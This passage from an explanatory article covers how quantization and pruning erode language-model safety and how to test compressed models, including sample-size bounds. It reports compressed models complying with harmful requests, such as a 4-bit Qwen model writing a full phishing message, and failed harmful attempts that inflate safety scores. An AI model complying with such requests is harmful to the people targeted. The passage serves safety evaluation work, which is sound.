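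A damaged model can also look safer because it complies with a harmful request but fails to carry it out. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* found that the rate of such failed attempts in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.5% to 12.8% after GPTQ quantization, and to 26.4% with SnapKV, which discards part of the attention cache. If a test counts only successful harm, these failures improve the score even though the model did not refuse.

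Honesty is especially vulnerable to this problem because it is hard to measure. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's training was meant to strengthen refusals, but it also raised TruthfulQA scores by 9 to 14 points in all four models. The models may have become more truthful, or they may just have become more cautious, which could help them avoid the test's misconceptions without making them more willing to admit a mistake to an impatient manager.

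### Testing the version people will use

Developers need to test the shrunken model itself, because neither theory nor results from a similar model can reliably predict what it will lose. Li and colleagues found that how much safety a model keeps after pruning varies with how developers trained it to be safe, so even two models of the same size may need different protection.

Averages aren't enough for this test, because new refusals can offset lost ones. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused to write a phishing message at 16 bits and wrote a complete one at 4 bits. To catch changes like this, Xu and colleagues used five test sets with 1,894 prompts in total.

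A test with few prompts can miss rare failures. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about $3/n$. Passing all twenty prompts in Xu and colleagues' quick diagnostic would still leave room for a failure rate of about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

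The bound covers only prompts like those in the test. Testing three hundred versions of the poisoning conversation would reveal little about how the model responds to a gas leak, so the developer still has to decide which emergencies to test separately.
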